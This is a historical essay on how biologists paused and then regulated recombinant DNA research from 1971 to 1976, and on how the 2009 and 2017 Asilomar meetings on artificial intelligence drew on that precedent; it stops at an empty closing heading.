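# The 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA as a model for AI self-governance

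## How biologists paused and then regulated their own experiments, 1971-1976

The International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules met at Asilomar in Pacific Grove, California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. About 150 people attended, most of them molecular biologists. Seven months earlier, leading researchers had asked their colleagues to stop certain genetic experiments, and the attendees had to decide whether to resume them and with what precautions. The rules they agreed on became the starting point for guidelines that the US government issued in 1976. The conference has since become a well-known example of scientists governing themselves, and people who work on artificial intelligence have used it as a model. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held an AI conference at the same site and published the 23 Asilomar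 AI Principles. How much the precedent can teach AI developers depends first on what the biologists did, which took five years and involved considerable disagreement.

Recombinant DNA is DNA made in a laboratory by joining pieces from different organisms. The experimenter extracts DNA from two sources and cuts both with restriction enzymes, bacterial proteins that cut the molecule at particular points. Some of these enzymes leave "sticky" ends, so a fragment from one source attaches to a fragment from the other. One fragment is the vector, or carrier, usually a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium) or the DNA of a virus. The experimenter then puts the joined molecule into a host cell, most often the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, and as the host divides, its descendants carry copies of the foreign DNA. By 1974 researchers had put frog and fruit-fly DNA into *E.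 coli* this way.

### From one postponed experiment to a moratorium

The worry began with Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, who wanted to use SV40, a monkey virus, to test whether a virus could carry a foreign gene into animal cells. His graduate student Janet Mertz started on the project in December 1970. According to Yi's (2025) history of the work, her proposal to put SV40 joined to a plasmid into bacteria caused alarm. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and makes human cells in a dish look like tumour cells, and the bacterium she planned to use, *E. coli*, lives in the human gut. Bacteria carrying the virus's genes might therefore spread them to people, and nobody knew how likely that was.

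Mertz had described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. On 28 June 1971 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. Berg spent the following months asking other scientists what they thought, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by the official who issued the federal guidelines. That autumn Berg postponed putting the hybrid into *E. coli* and asked Pollack to help him organise a meeting on the hazards of tumour viruses.

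That meeting, in January 1973, was the first of the two at Asilomar. About 100 scientists came, nearly all American, and the organisers did not invite the press. They found no evidence that any known virus caused human cancer. Early polio vaccine had accidentally contained SV40. The available information on the several million people who had received the vaccine showed no change in cancer rates, but a fuller study had not yet been done. The published proceedings do not mention recombinant DNA.

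Meanwhile the technique was becoming much easier. In 1972 a student in Herbert Boyer's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, isolated a restriction enzyme called EcoRI, and Mertz discovered that it leaves sticky ends. In June 1973 Boyer told the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids that EcoRI could splice DNA of different origins. He and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had used it to join two plasmids, each with a gene for resistance to a different antibiotic. Two listeners asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to schedule a discussion of the dangers. On the last morning, the participants still present discussed them for about half an hour and voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. In their letter to its president, Singer and Söll (1973) warned that the method could eventually create new viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature"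 and suggested a study committee.

The Academy asked Berg to lead it. By then the danger was less hypothetical than in 1971, because other laboratories were asking for the new plasmids. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some of the requests came from scientists planning the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. He gathered six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 17 April 1974. One of them, Norton Zinder, said that if they "had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do these experiments. They did so in a letter signed by eleven scientists, including Boyer and Cohen, who had the most to lose from a delay.

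In that letter Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in voluntarily deferring two types of experiment:

- **Type 1** covered new self-copying plasmids that might give a bacterial strain antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make a toxin, where the strain did not already have it. It also covered plasmids with new combinations of resistance to antibiotics in clinical use, unless those combinations already existed in nature.
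- **Type 2** covered joining any DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself independently, such as plasmids or the DNA of other viruses.

They asked researchers to weigh carefully, but not to abandon, plans to join animal DNA to plasmids or to bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The concern was that many animal cells contain sequences in common with tumour viruses. They also asked for an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of biomedical research, and an international meeting early in 1975.

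The signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". A later calculation shows why their choice of experiments was still sensible. The National Institutes of Health's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), a draft environmental impact statement, argued that foreign DNA will usually slow a bacterium's growth. If an altered strain starts as 90 percent of a population but grows 10 percent more slowly than its natural counterpart, it falls to one cell in a million after 207 generations, or about eight days at one generation an hour. Antibiotic resistance is the obvious exception, because the altered strain survives wherever people use the drug. Type 1 was aimed at that case.

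Reactions to the letter differed. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum pledging to stop the Type 1 work he was already doing. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, complained that the letter was pompous. The version in *Nature* had dropped a word, which made the letter look like a ban on his long-standing research. Despite the protests, scientists universally observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

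### The conference of February 1975

Published counts of the participants differ slightly, mostly because only some include journalists and staff. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues) lists 155 people: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. Attendance was by invitation, and Berg decided the final list. The organisers wanted people who were doing or planning recombinant DNA work, plus experts who could help assess its hazards. Journalists could attend if they filed no stories until the conference ended.

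Three working groups with very different approaches brought draft rules. The plasmid group, led by Richard Novick, proposed an elaborate classification of experiments with strict precautions. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, feared that its recommendations would become law. Anderson asked which members of the group had ever handled organisms that cause epidemics, and they conceded that they had little such experience. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted the moratorium lifted without such categorical restrictions, and Singer demanded to know what had changed in six months.

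The animal virus group, by contrast, produced two pages. Most members thought that the National Cancer Institute's existing rules for moderate-risk tumour viruses were adequate for the great majority of experiments. Andrew Lewis, who worked with hybrid viruses at NIH, was the only dissenter and wanted no such experiments until safer vectors existed. The group working on DNA from animals and other complex organisms put all "shotgun" experiments, which clone random fragments of a whole genome, into its highest hazard class. This dismayed researchers who would have needed laboratories of a kind that hardly existed.

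Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, offered a solution in a session he led on biological containment, the use of host organisms and vectors that are unlikely to survive or spread outside the laboratory. If researchers used a weakened bacterium, safety would no longer depend entirely on doors, filters and careful handling. Some of the bacteriophage specialists worked late that night and had a design for a safer vector by morning. A day later the virus group endorsed both biological and physical containment, and Lewis's position looked less isolated.

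Whether K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, could pass plasmids to other gut bacteria got less attention than it deserved. Anderson and a colleague presented evidence that this was unlikely, and Novick's report contained calculations on the point, but Fredrickson judges that the debate moved too fast for anyone to absorb them. Scientists did not rule out the conversion of K-12 into an epidemic strain as a serious hazard until 1977, after another conference. The precautions of 1975 therefore rested partly on a fear that data available at the time might have reduced.

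Three lawyers spoke on the Wednesday evening. Daniel Singer, Maxine Singer's husband, discussed the social responsibility of scientists, and Alexander Capron told the participants that government would insist on a say. Roger Dworkin, a law professor at Indiana University, explained that they might be liable if their work injured anyone, and that the federal workplace safety agency might have authority over their laboratories. In *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* (1978), Dworkin wrote that lawyers would have found the point elementary, but the scientists found it "novel, shocking, and frightening". He advised them to err towards overregulating themselves if they wanted to avoid outside control.

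The organisers spent most of that night drafting the conference statement, and the next day several of them told Dworkin that the legal session had had a major effect on it. Dworkin had spoken at that session, so he is not a neutral witness, but Fredrickson similarly reports that the scientists resolved to stand together and the organisers saw that they had to produce something definitive.

The organisers distributed the draft at 8:30 on Thursday morning, and the meeting had to end by noon. Berg hoped to avoid formal ballots, but Brenner forced a vote on the central proposition: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." It passed overwhelmingly. Amendments came from the floor so quickly that Dworkin struggled to write them down, and when people asked for fuller discussion, others reminded them of the deadline. Lederberg complained that the organisers were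 railroading the group. As the lunch bell rang, Berg called for a vote on the whole text as a provisional statement. Cohen protested that he could not support wording he had not seen. Four or five people voted against the statement, including Cohen, Lederberg and Watson.

Dworkin compared the procedure to a colonial New England town meeting, in which the selectmen proposed and the townspeople ratified. After the vote, the organisers redrafted the text to reflect the ballots and later written comments. They also removed a section that the participants had never discussed, and attached to their report an outline of how institutions might monitor compliance. The Academy approved the summary statement in May, and *Science* published it in June.

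### Matching containment to risk

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, based the scheme on two principles. Researchers had to make containment an essential part of experimental design, and its effectiveness had to match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They expected estimating the risks to be "difficult and intuitive at first", so they wanted precautions to start strict and change as knowledge improved.

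Containment had four levels and took two forms, physical and biological, which could partly substitute for each other. Physical containment means the equipment, rooms and procedures that keep organisms from escaping. Biological containment means using hosts and vectors that are less able to grow outside the laboratory. If a researcher could show that this ability was substantially reduced, the physical requirements might loosen.

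| Risk level | Experiments it was meant for | Physical containment | Host and vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that researchers can assess accurately and expect to be minimal | Ordinary clinical laboratory practice: coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | No special requirement |
| Low | New kinds of organism, but no sign of appreciable ecological change, significantly greater virulence or untreatable infection | No pipetting by mouth, access for laboratory staff only, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols | Existing ones, until safer ones become available |
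| Moderate | A probability of creating an agent with significant potential to cause disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, transfers inside safety cabinets, filtered vacuum lines, air pressure below that outside | Appreciably impaired ability to multiply outside the laboratory |
| High | Potentially severe effects and a serious hazard to staff or the public | Air locks, clothing changes, showers, treatment of exhaust air and all waste | Rigorously tested, with growth confined to the laboratory |

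Suppose a researcher in 1975 wanted to clone random fragments of frog DNA in *E. coli*. Because frogs are cold-blooded vertebrates, she could work in a low-risk laboratory with the safest host and vector available, unless the species made a dangerous product. She would limit access to the room, stop pipetting by mouth and use a safety cabinet for blending. If she switched to monkey DNA, she would have to move up to moderate-risk containment and use a host and vector shown to have restricted growth. The rules were stricter because biologists thought DNA from warm-blooded animals, and above all from primates, was more likely to contain hidden viruses able to infect people.

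The Asilomar summary statement required moderate or high containment for experiments that would make an established human pathogen resistant to another useful antibiotic, depending on how virulent the organism was. A very virulent one required the full high-risk facility, with entry through an air lock, a change of clothes, a shower at every exit, and equipment to disinfect air, liquids and solid waste. Wherever the statement prescribed high-risk containment for a class of experiment, the wording was "moderate or high", which left investigators a good deal of judgement in the cases that mattered most.

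The "Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules" ruled out three kinds of experiment for the time being. The first was cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms (the top three of five classes in a US government list), and the second was cloning DNA that contained toxin genes. The third was growing more than 10 litres of any culture whose recombinant DNA could make a product harmful to people, animals or plants.

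### The NIH Guidelines of 1976

NIH had set up the advisory committee requested in the 1974 letter, and the committee met immediately after the conference. NIH adopted the Asilomar recommendations as interim rules on the committee's advice. Detailed rules took another sixteen months. A first full draft in July 1975 drew many critical letters, mostly from people who thought it was too lax. In December the committee went through three competing versions and voted on them item by item.

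A public meeting followed in February 1976. In the comments that accompany *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the biologist Robert Sinsheimer argued that vectors would inevitably escape and that nobody could recall them, whereas a government could halt production of the pesticide DDT. He wanted researchers to use a microbe with no association with humans or other animals. Berg replied that biologists knew *E. coli* better than any alternative, so it was the best candidate for a safe host, and that people could invent equally frightening scenarios for any known organism. NIH kept *E. coli* K-12 but urged scientists to develop other hosts.

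NIH released its guidelines on 23 June 1976. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, describes what they took from Asilomar: a list of forbidden experiments, containment in proportion to hazard for the rest, high precautions at the start, and review at least once a year. The four risk levels became four grades of physical containment, P1 to P4. NIH added a separate scale for biological containment with *E. coli* K-12. EK1 covered most existing hosts and vectors. EK2 required laboratory tests showing that no more than about one in 100 million cells could maintain the foreign DNA in natural conditions. EK3 also required confirmation in animals.

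The National Institutes of Health (1976) said in its press release that the Asilomar recommendations would have allowed research under less strict conditions than its new guidelines did. The three experiments above show the difference. Frog DNA still needed only a P2 laboratory, the second grade, but it now also needed a certified EK2 host and vector unless the DNA came from embryonic or germ-line tissue. Monkey DNA, a moderate risk in 1975, now required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. Nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system for certification, so the work had to be done in a P4 laboratory, and few existed. Time described a new one at NIH as a white trailer behind a barbed-wire fence. NIH now prohibited the antibiotic experiment if the microbe was not known to acquire the resistance naturally and the result could compromise a drug's use against disease. It also prohibited the deliberate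 release of any organism containing recombinant DNA, and experiments likely to make plant diseases more virulent or able to attack more species.

NIH enforced these rules through its grants. Applicants had to estimate the hazards of their work and describe their containment, their institutions had to set up biohazard committees to certify the facilities, and NIH's scientific reviewers checked both. As the Congressional Research Service (1982) explains, the original rules bound only research that NIH supported, and other federal agencies later agreed to require compliance from the scientists they funded. By January 1977 these agencies included the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense. Companies that paid for their own experiments had no such obligation, and Singer could say only that she expected extensive voluntary compliance from them.

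## Why the rules held, and what the 1975 conference left out

From 1976, NIH could deny funding to researchers who ignored its guidelines. The moratorium of July 1974 was only a published request and carried no such penalty, yet scientists kept to it for seven months. The moratorium and the later rules therefore need somewhat different explanations.

### Why scientists complied

The rules held partly because the field was small and open. Fredrickson describes a largely self-regulating profession whose members met often and shared materials and results. Many heard about the moratorium from colleagues before they could read about it. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, report that two signatories presented its contents at meetings in Belgium and New York State some weeks before publication. Scientists also had little to gain from breaking the moratorium in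 secret, because they get credit for a discovery by publishing it, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the breach to the people who had asked for the pause.

But knowing one another was not enough to make scientists keep an agreement. Andrew Lewis, the lone dissenter in the 1975 virus group, worked on hybrids of SV40 and a respiratory virus, and other laboratories wanted samples. In August 1971 James Watson, whom he had never met, walked up to him at a meeting and listed ways of forcing him to share them. NIH later required outside researchers to sign a memorandum about precautions before receiving such viruses. According to Fredrickson, a number of them broke the agreement, though they belonged to the same small community that observed the moratorium in the same few years. One difference may be that the memorandum was private, whereas the moratorium was public. *Asilomar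 1975 and 2025* (2026), a post on the Making Science Public blog about the language of the conference, treats the scientists' announcements as speech acts, meaning that declaring their restraint in front of witnesses also committed them to it.

The moratorium was also narrow, and the planned conference gave it an end date. An open-ended pause would have been much harder to maintain. On the third morning of the conference, the activist group Science for the People circulated a letter, signed by several molecular biologists, asking that the moratorium continue with no fixed end date until the public had a real part in the decision. The participants never formally discussed it.

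According to the National Library of Medicine, NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects, and researchers were already used to taking guidance from its committees. NIH funding is probably the main reason the guidelines held after 1976, because the threat of losing a grant also influenced researchers who thought the precautions were silly. It explains the earlier pause less well.

Commercial interests were weak in 1975, but researchers from Merck, General Electric and the drug company Searle attended the conference. Cobb (2025) recounts in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that a few weeks beforehand, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. The scientists kept their reputation for disinterest partly by luck. Cobb thinks that if the patent application had become public,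 the whole exercise would have looked like a way to get rich quickly.

Containment let scientists end the pause. Guttinger (2017), in *Trust in Science*, explains that a precautionary ban puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, but they can only produce that proof by doing research, so they need somewhere to do it safely. His example is the ban on using electronic devices during takeoff and landing. Manufacturers could test for interference in empty planes on the ground, and their results helped end the ban. Secure laboratories and weakened bacteria likewise let scientists study recombinant DNA safely. Scientists could afford these measures largely because their funder paid. When Harvard University wanted to turn two rooms into a P3 laboratory, the second-strictest grade, NIH provided $500,000, according to *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*, Leber's (2025) history of the American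 debate.

Finally, the lawyers' warnings had led the scientists to expect something worse if they failed. Capron recalled in a report by Michigan Public (2025) that "there would be others who would step in". Cobb likewise concludes that most participants chose reform over the status quo because they feared harsher federal regulation.

All of these conditions were present at once, so the case cannot show which were necessary. The order of events suggests that publicity and a short deadline mattered most in 1974, and that grant money mattered most after 1976.

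### How the rules reached Europe

Many European biologists suspected that the moratorium would help the Americans. Charles Weissmann, a molecular biologist in Zürich, reported in 1975 that one colleague saw a "closed shop" in which American laboratories had obtained the first interesting results and were now discouraging everyone else from using the technique.

Weissmann sat on the council of the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), a private association of leading scientists founded in 1964. A treaty body of Western European governments paid for EMBO's programme, so EMBO could speak to both the laboratories and the ministries. More than half of the 35 Europeans at the 1975 conference were EMBO members, and the governments contributed about $6,000 towards travel. That July, EMBO's delegates advised the governments to use the Asilomar report and a British one as interim guidance.

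EMBO's advisory committee on recombinant DNA took the decisive step at a meeting at Heathrow Airport in February 1976, when it proposed that Western Europe adopt the forthcoming NIH Guidelines. In Cassata and de Chadarevian's reconstruction, the committee reasoned that estimates of risk were mostly conjecture, so Europeans had no better basis for rules of their own. Britain was the exception and set up a national board that judged experiments case by case and included representatives of laboratory workers and the public. EMBO eventually left each country to choose between the American and British systems.

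Under common rules, no country's scientists gained much by being less careful than their neighbours, but each country had a reason to stop the others from becoming stricter. The Heathrow committee regarded the NIH Guidelines as "the upper limit of stringency necessary", and Weissmann wrote to NIH's deputy director for science that the evidence did not justify tightening them further. The journalist Nicholas Wade described EMBO's influence at the time as a kind of veto power.

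### Cambridge and Congress

The best-known public dispute was over a laboratory planned at Harvard. In the spring of 1976 some of the university's biologists objected to it, above all Ruth Hubbard and her husband George Wald, a Nobel laureate. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, learned of the plan from a newspaper. The city council held two public hearings and appointed a committee of citizens to assess the risks. In 1977 it passed the first local ordinance on recombinant DNA in the United States. The research went ahead, and Cambridge later became a world centre of biotechnology.

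People often cite the Cambridge episode as a model of public participation. Leber argues that historians, journalists and the politicians involved have inflated it into a myth, and that the events were less revolutionary. Even on his reading, the ordinance matters here because it became law, contrary to the National Library of Medicine's statement that none of the federal, state and local controls proposed in the 1970s did.

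Congress came closer to taking control from the scientists than it does in the usual story. Legislators drafted bills to govern laboratory research, and opponents sought court injunctions against it. Fredrickson describes half a decade of recriminations. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists at Asilomar "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." No national statute followed, but NIH added a few public-interest representatives to its advisory committee to answer such criticism. Self-governance survived in a mixed form. Scientists wrote most of the rules, a government agency enforced them through grants, and legislators were ready to replace them.

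### Why NIH relaxed the rules

NIH did not loosen the rules substantially until December 1978, and accounts differ on why it did. According to the National Library of Medicine, a few years of experience showed that the dangers were minimal. *Scientific slop* (Greenbaum, 2026), an article about AI in genetics, says instead that the containment framework gave way within a decade "as competitive pressures mounted". Susan Wright, a historian of the controls in the United States and Britain and author of *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (2016), also rejects the idea that policy simply followed the facts, because much scientific uncertainty remained.

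Later evidence eased the fears about recombinant DNA. By 1977, specialists had dismissed the fear that E. coli K-12 could become epidemic. In January 1978, NIH and EMBO brought virologists from seven countries to Ascot, England. The virologists concluded that cloning a virus's DNA in bacteria was no more dangerous than working with the virus itself, and usually less so. In an EMBO experiment, researchers joined the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, to other DNA and measured how well the products infected mouse cells. None was as infective as plain polyoma DNA, and most were much less so.

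The dates make this simple account hard to accept, however. EMBO's committee had the polyoma results only by February 1980, more than a year after NIH had relaxed its rules. The committee had also called those rules an upper limit in February 1976, before it had tested anything.

Countries also competed quite openly. By the end of 1977 France had drafted looser guidelines, and French regulators approved an experiment with adenovirus DNA in a P3 laboratory when the American rules required the stricter P4. That December John Tooze, EMBO's executive secretary, argued at NIH's public hearing that the American requirements were too strict. According to *The New York Times*, a British scientist said at the hearing that Europeans were already doing studies that the United States still barred. The Ascot workshop followed about six weeks later. NIH included most of the workshop's recommendations in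 the 1978 revision of its guidelines, which also suggested that people who wanted special precautions should now have to justify them.

On this record, the evidence explains why the rules were loosened, and competition explains much of the speed. If competition had been the only cause, the rules should have collapsed for every kind of experiment, but they did not. In 1980 EMBO's committee still wanted to separate the very few experiments with a scientific case for a significant hazard from the vast majority, and Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, notes that the biosafety protocols are still in force in the United States. The weakness lies in who judged the evidence. The experts at Ascot were virologists, whose field stood to gain from looser rules, and the organisers did not officially invite the British board that included members of the public.

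### What the organisers kept off the agenda

Critics such as Wright and Cobb object less to the rules than to what the conference left out. Biological weapons are the starkest omission. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) reports that the organisers knew many participants were worried about these weapons but excluded the subject, on the ground that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already covered it. A statement accompanying the final declaration mentioned biological warfare only weakly. Yet the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and according to Cobb, members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. At the end of the conference, a Soviet spokesman told participants that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community.

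The conference also left out human genetic modification. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign site GMWatch, said that the conference focused "on the means, not the ends", dealing with the safety of the new tools. The participants did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms either, which they felt unable to assess.

*CRISPR Democracy*, an essay by Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha in *Issues in Science and Technology*, builds a general argument from these omissions. The experts first reduced the question to the risks they understood best, laboratory accidents. Everyone else then had to defer to them, because they did know most about those risks. Scientists could later dismiss people who raised other concerns as ignorant of the science. The essay's main example is genetically modified crops. Farmers, ecologists and consumers fought for years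 over biodiversity, patents and control of the food supply, none of which the conference had discussed. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) adds that self-regulation may protect scientists' autonomy for a while but has bred distrust in the long run.

The first half of this argument is convincing, because the conference did define the problem narrowly and its members had an interest in doing so. The causal claim about crops is weaker. Governments and companies made the planting decisions years later, and a few hours of discussion in 1975 might not have changed them.

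Berg's explanation was that a narrow agenda made agreement possible. The last morning of the conference supports this, since the participants barely got through the containment rules before lunch. But it does not explain why nobody arranged for another body to take up the issues the conference left out. European governments made a similar arrangement that same year, when they confined EMBO's committee to technical matters and asked it to keep in touch with a European Science Foundation group that was to study ethics and social responsibility.

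James Watson made the opposite complaint, that the precautions were unnecessary. He heckled at the conference that nobody could even measure the risks. He had been more cautious at the 1973 meeting. When a colleague there suggested that five or ten deaths might be acceptable for progress against cancer, Watson replied that he could not accept them so easily, because the victims might have nothing to do with the research. He turned out to be right that the danger was small, but his argument in 1975 did not establish it. If nobody could measure the risks, nobody could know that they were negligible, and a seven-month pause was a fairly short delay in which to find out more.

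### Attempts to repeat it

In 2000 Capron brought many of the original leaders back to Asilomar, along with historians, ethicists and officials, to discuss whether the 1975 outcome would still be possible, or even desirable. In his essay *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2015), he reports their consensus that the conference had succeeded only because its organisers deliberately limited it to safety. He doubts that the same limit would work for gene editing, where little now separates basic research from clinical use and the ethical questions are central.

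Biologists tried a similar approach anyway with CRISPR-Cas9, a new tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place and is much cheaper and easier to use than earlier methods. In January 2015 eighteen people, mainly biologists, met in Napa, California. In the proposal that followed, Berg, David Baltimore (another organiser of the 1975 conference) and others strongly discouraged anyone from using gene editing clinically to make changes that children would inherit. Laboratory research could continue, so neither the Chinese scientists who edited non-viable embryos nor the British team that received permission for embryo research in 2016 breached the proposal.

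In November 2018, on the eve of an international summit on human genome editing, news broke that the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui had implanted edited embryos, and babies had already been born (Barlevy, Juengst and colleagues, 2024, *Governing with public engagement*). In 2025 three cell and gene therapy organisations called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable human genome editing.

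Guttinger had argued the year before He's announcement that the 1975 strategy could not work for edited human embryos. Biologists could study an altered bacterium in a sealed room and relax the rules as they learned more. They cannot do this with an edited embryo that becomes a person, because some effects may appear only as that person grows up, or in the next generation. Other conditions that helped the 1975 rules hold had also weakened. The technique was easy and had spread well beyond a small circle of colleagues, and universities were already fighting over patents that might bring in a billion dollars. Barlevy and colleagues want an international consortium of funders to promote responsible research, and an office under the World Health Organization to receive anonymous warnings. These proposals would restore the influential funders and the good chance of noticing a breach that biologists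 had in the 1970s.

Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016) are more hopeful. In *Self-Regulation of Science*, they acknowledge that recent failures, including incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2014, seem to show that scientists cannot regulate themselves, but argue that history proves self-regulation feasible. However, the history they rely on is that of the first NIH Guidelines, so they are citing the original success again rather than a second example.

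The fiftieth-anniversary meeting, held at Asilomar in February 2025, was much broader than the original. About 300 people from six continents attended, including social scientists, activists, artists and members of Indigenous groups. They discussed biological weapons, synthetic cells, AI in biotechnology, the release of modified organisms and public involvement. The agenda was about as wide as critics of the 1975 conference could have wanted, but the participants produced no joint statement. Instead, they spent the next three months drafting what they called "entreaties", and the organisers published any that at least 10 percent of attendees, or about 30 people, endorsed. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* gives the total as 27. The lack of a joint statement and the low threshold for publication are decent evidence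 for Berg's view that breadth makes agreement harder. Even with such a wide agenda, according to Cobb, the meeting held no debate on human genetic engineering or on experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

One of its working groups considered a recent case of voluntary restraint. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genome sequences, had left out the sequences of known viruses that infect people, so that nobody could use the model to design one. Within a month of its publication, a user had put the missing data back and posted the altered model online.

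## Why the Future of Life Institute took its AI conference to Asilomar in 2017

AI researchers had already met at Asilomar, partly for its symbolism, eight years before the Future of Life Institute did. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a study of AI's long-term effects on society. He and Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University, chaired it. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including the two chairs. They worked by email and telephone for several months and then met at Asilomar at the end of February 2009.

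Horvitz and Selman wrote in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) that they chose Asilomar mainly because it is "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". They also liked the association with 1975 and hoped to write a report as crisp and readable as the biologists' had been, but they added that "the symbolism stops there". The biologists had met during a moratorium and needed a quick decision, whereas AI researchers called progress in their field somewhat disappointing. Most of the panel doubted that computers would start designing ever more intelligent computers, and the panel suggested explaining to the public how unlikely such radical outcomes were.

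Selman became more concerned over the next five years. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides on the institute's website, he reported that many AI researchers now saw progress accelerating, mainly because machines were at last learning to see and hear. He still thought the 1975 solution would be hard to copy. Containment had dealt with much of the risk from recombinant DNA, and biologists could ban particular experiments. AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but they could hardly restrict the underlying technologies, such as face recognition, which already existed, or the autonomy that self-driving cars need. He preferred to build safeguards into the systems themselves, perhaps including separate AI modules to monitor them as they ran.

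### From Puerto Rico to Asilomar

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 with four others, including Jaan Tallinn, who had helped create Skype. Its first large conference on AI took place in Puerto Rico in January 2015. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) explains that he wanted to move the discussion "from worrying to working", so the organisers prepared a list of safety research that people could start at once. They barred journalists because Tegmark thought the press would emphasise disagreements. Elon Musk gave $10 million for research grants. About 300 teams applied for a total of about $100 million, and 37 received grants. More than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting the research, and its strongest warning was about "pitfalls".

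The conference at Asilomar ran from 5 to 8 January 2017, after a workshop for the grant-holders. The organisers' reasons for choosing the site are less clear than later accounts suggest. *Beneficial AI 2017*, the institute's page for the event (Conn, 2017), calls the conference a sequel to Puerto Rico, as does Tegmark's epilogue. Neither mentions 1975, and nor does the announcement in the *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) or the institute's account of how it drafted the principles. The best evidence of a deliberate link is that the organising committee included Horvitz and Selman, who certainly knew the site's significance. Conn identifies them on the event page as the chairs of the AAAI panel.

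So the organisers probably had 1975 in mind, but in these accounts they did not argue that AI should follow its example. Other people drew the parallel. A reader did so in the first comment under *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), an attendee's post on the blog Slate Star Codex, and complained that the biologists had put on a good show for the public while delaying science. Two Canadian scholars, Blue and Hogan, went further in *Getting democracy wrong* (2024), claiming that the institute adopted the Asilomar model of expert rule-making.

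Blue and Hogan also report that over 1,000 people attended, which is almost certainly a mistake. Conn's page lists 157 attendees, and IIIM, an Icelandic research institute whose director was there, puts attendance at 150, about the same as in 1975. Blue and Hogan may have confused attendance with signatures, since the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, England (CSER, 2017) reported that more than 1,500 people had signed the principles by the end of that January.

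### Making the principles

By late 2016 the White House, Stanford University, an engineering association and an industry partnership had all published recommendations on AI. Lucas Perry of the Future of Life Institute extracted the opinions from these documents, and his colleagues merged similar ones into a single list. A month before the conference they sent the list to the participants, who suggested changes and additions, and the staff revised it heavily. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended, told the institute that the result was something like a "meta-analysis" of the earlier proposals.

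At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles that interested them most and sometimes produced competing versions of the same one. The organisers then surveyed everybody on each version. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), all 23 principles on the final list had the support of at least 90 percent of participants, and some had more than 97 percent. A principle warning against strong assumptions about whether advanced AI would be conscious got 88 percent, so the organisers dropped it, although it was one of Tegmark's favourites.

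Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex found the small-group session hilarious. He considered most of the principles "generic platitudes", yet some people became very invested in them, and his girlfriend told him that other tables "did everything short of come to blows". He thought the conference mattered because it made everyone believe that everyone agreed, whether or not they did. One of the most popular talks was about "breaking the taboo" on AI safety research, and the speaker described a postdoc and his professor who had each been studying the subject in secret from the other. Prominent researchers, including public sceptics of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), watched their peers applaud this talk.

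The published reactions of signatories support him. The Capability Caution principle states that "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, took it as a reason to assume that AI will become as capable as possible and to prepare for that. Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed with the wording but disliked what it seemed to imply, because he considered job losses and terrorism much more urgent than machines escaping control. A 90 percent threshold encourages wording that both men could sign, because a draft that settled their dispute would probably have failed.

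### Comparing the two outputs
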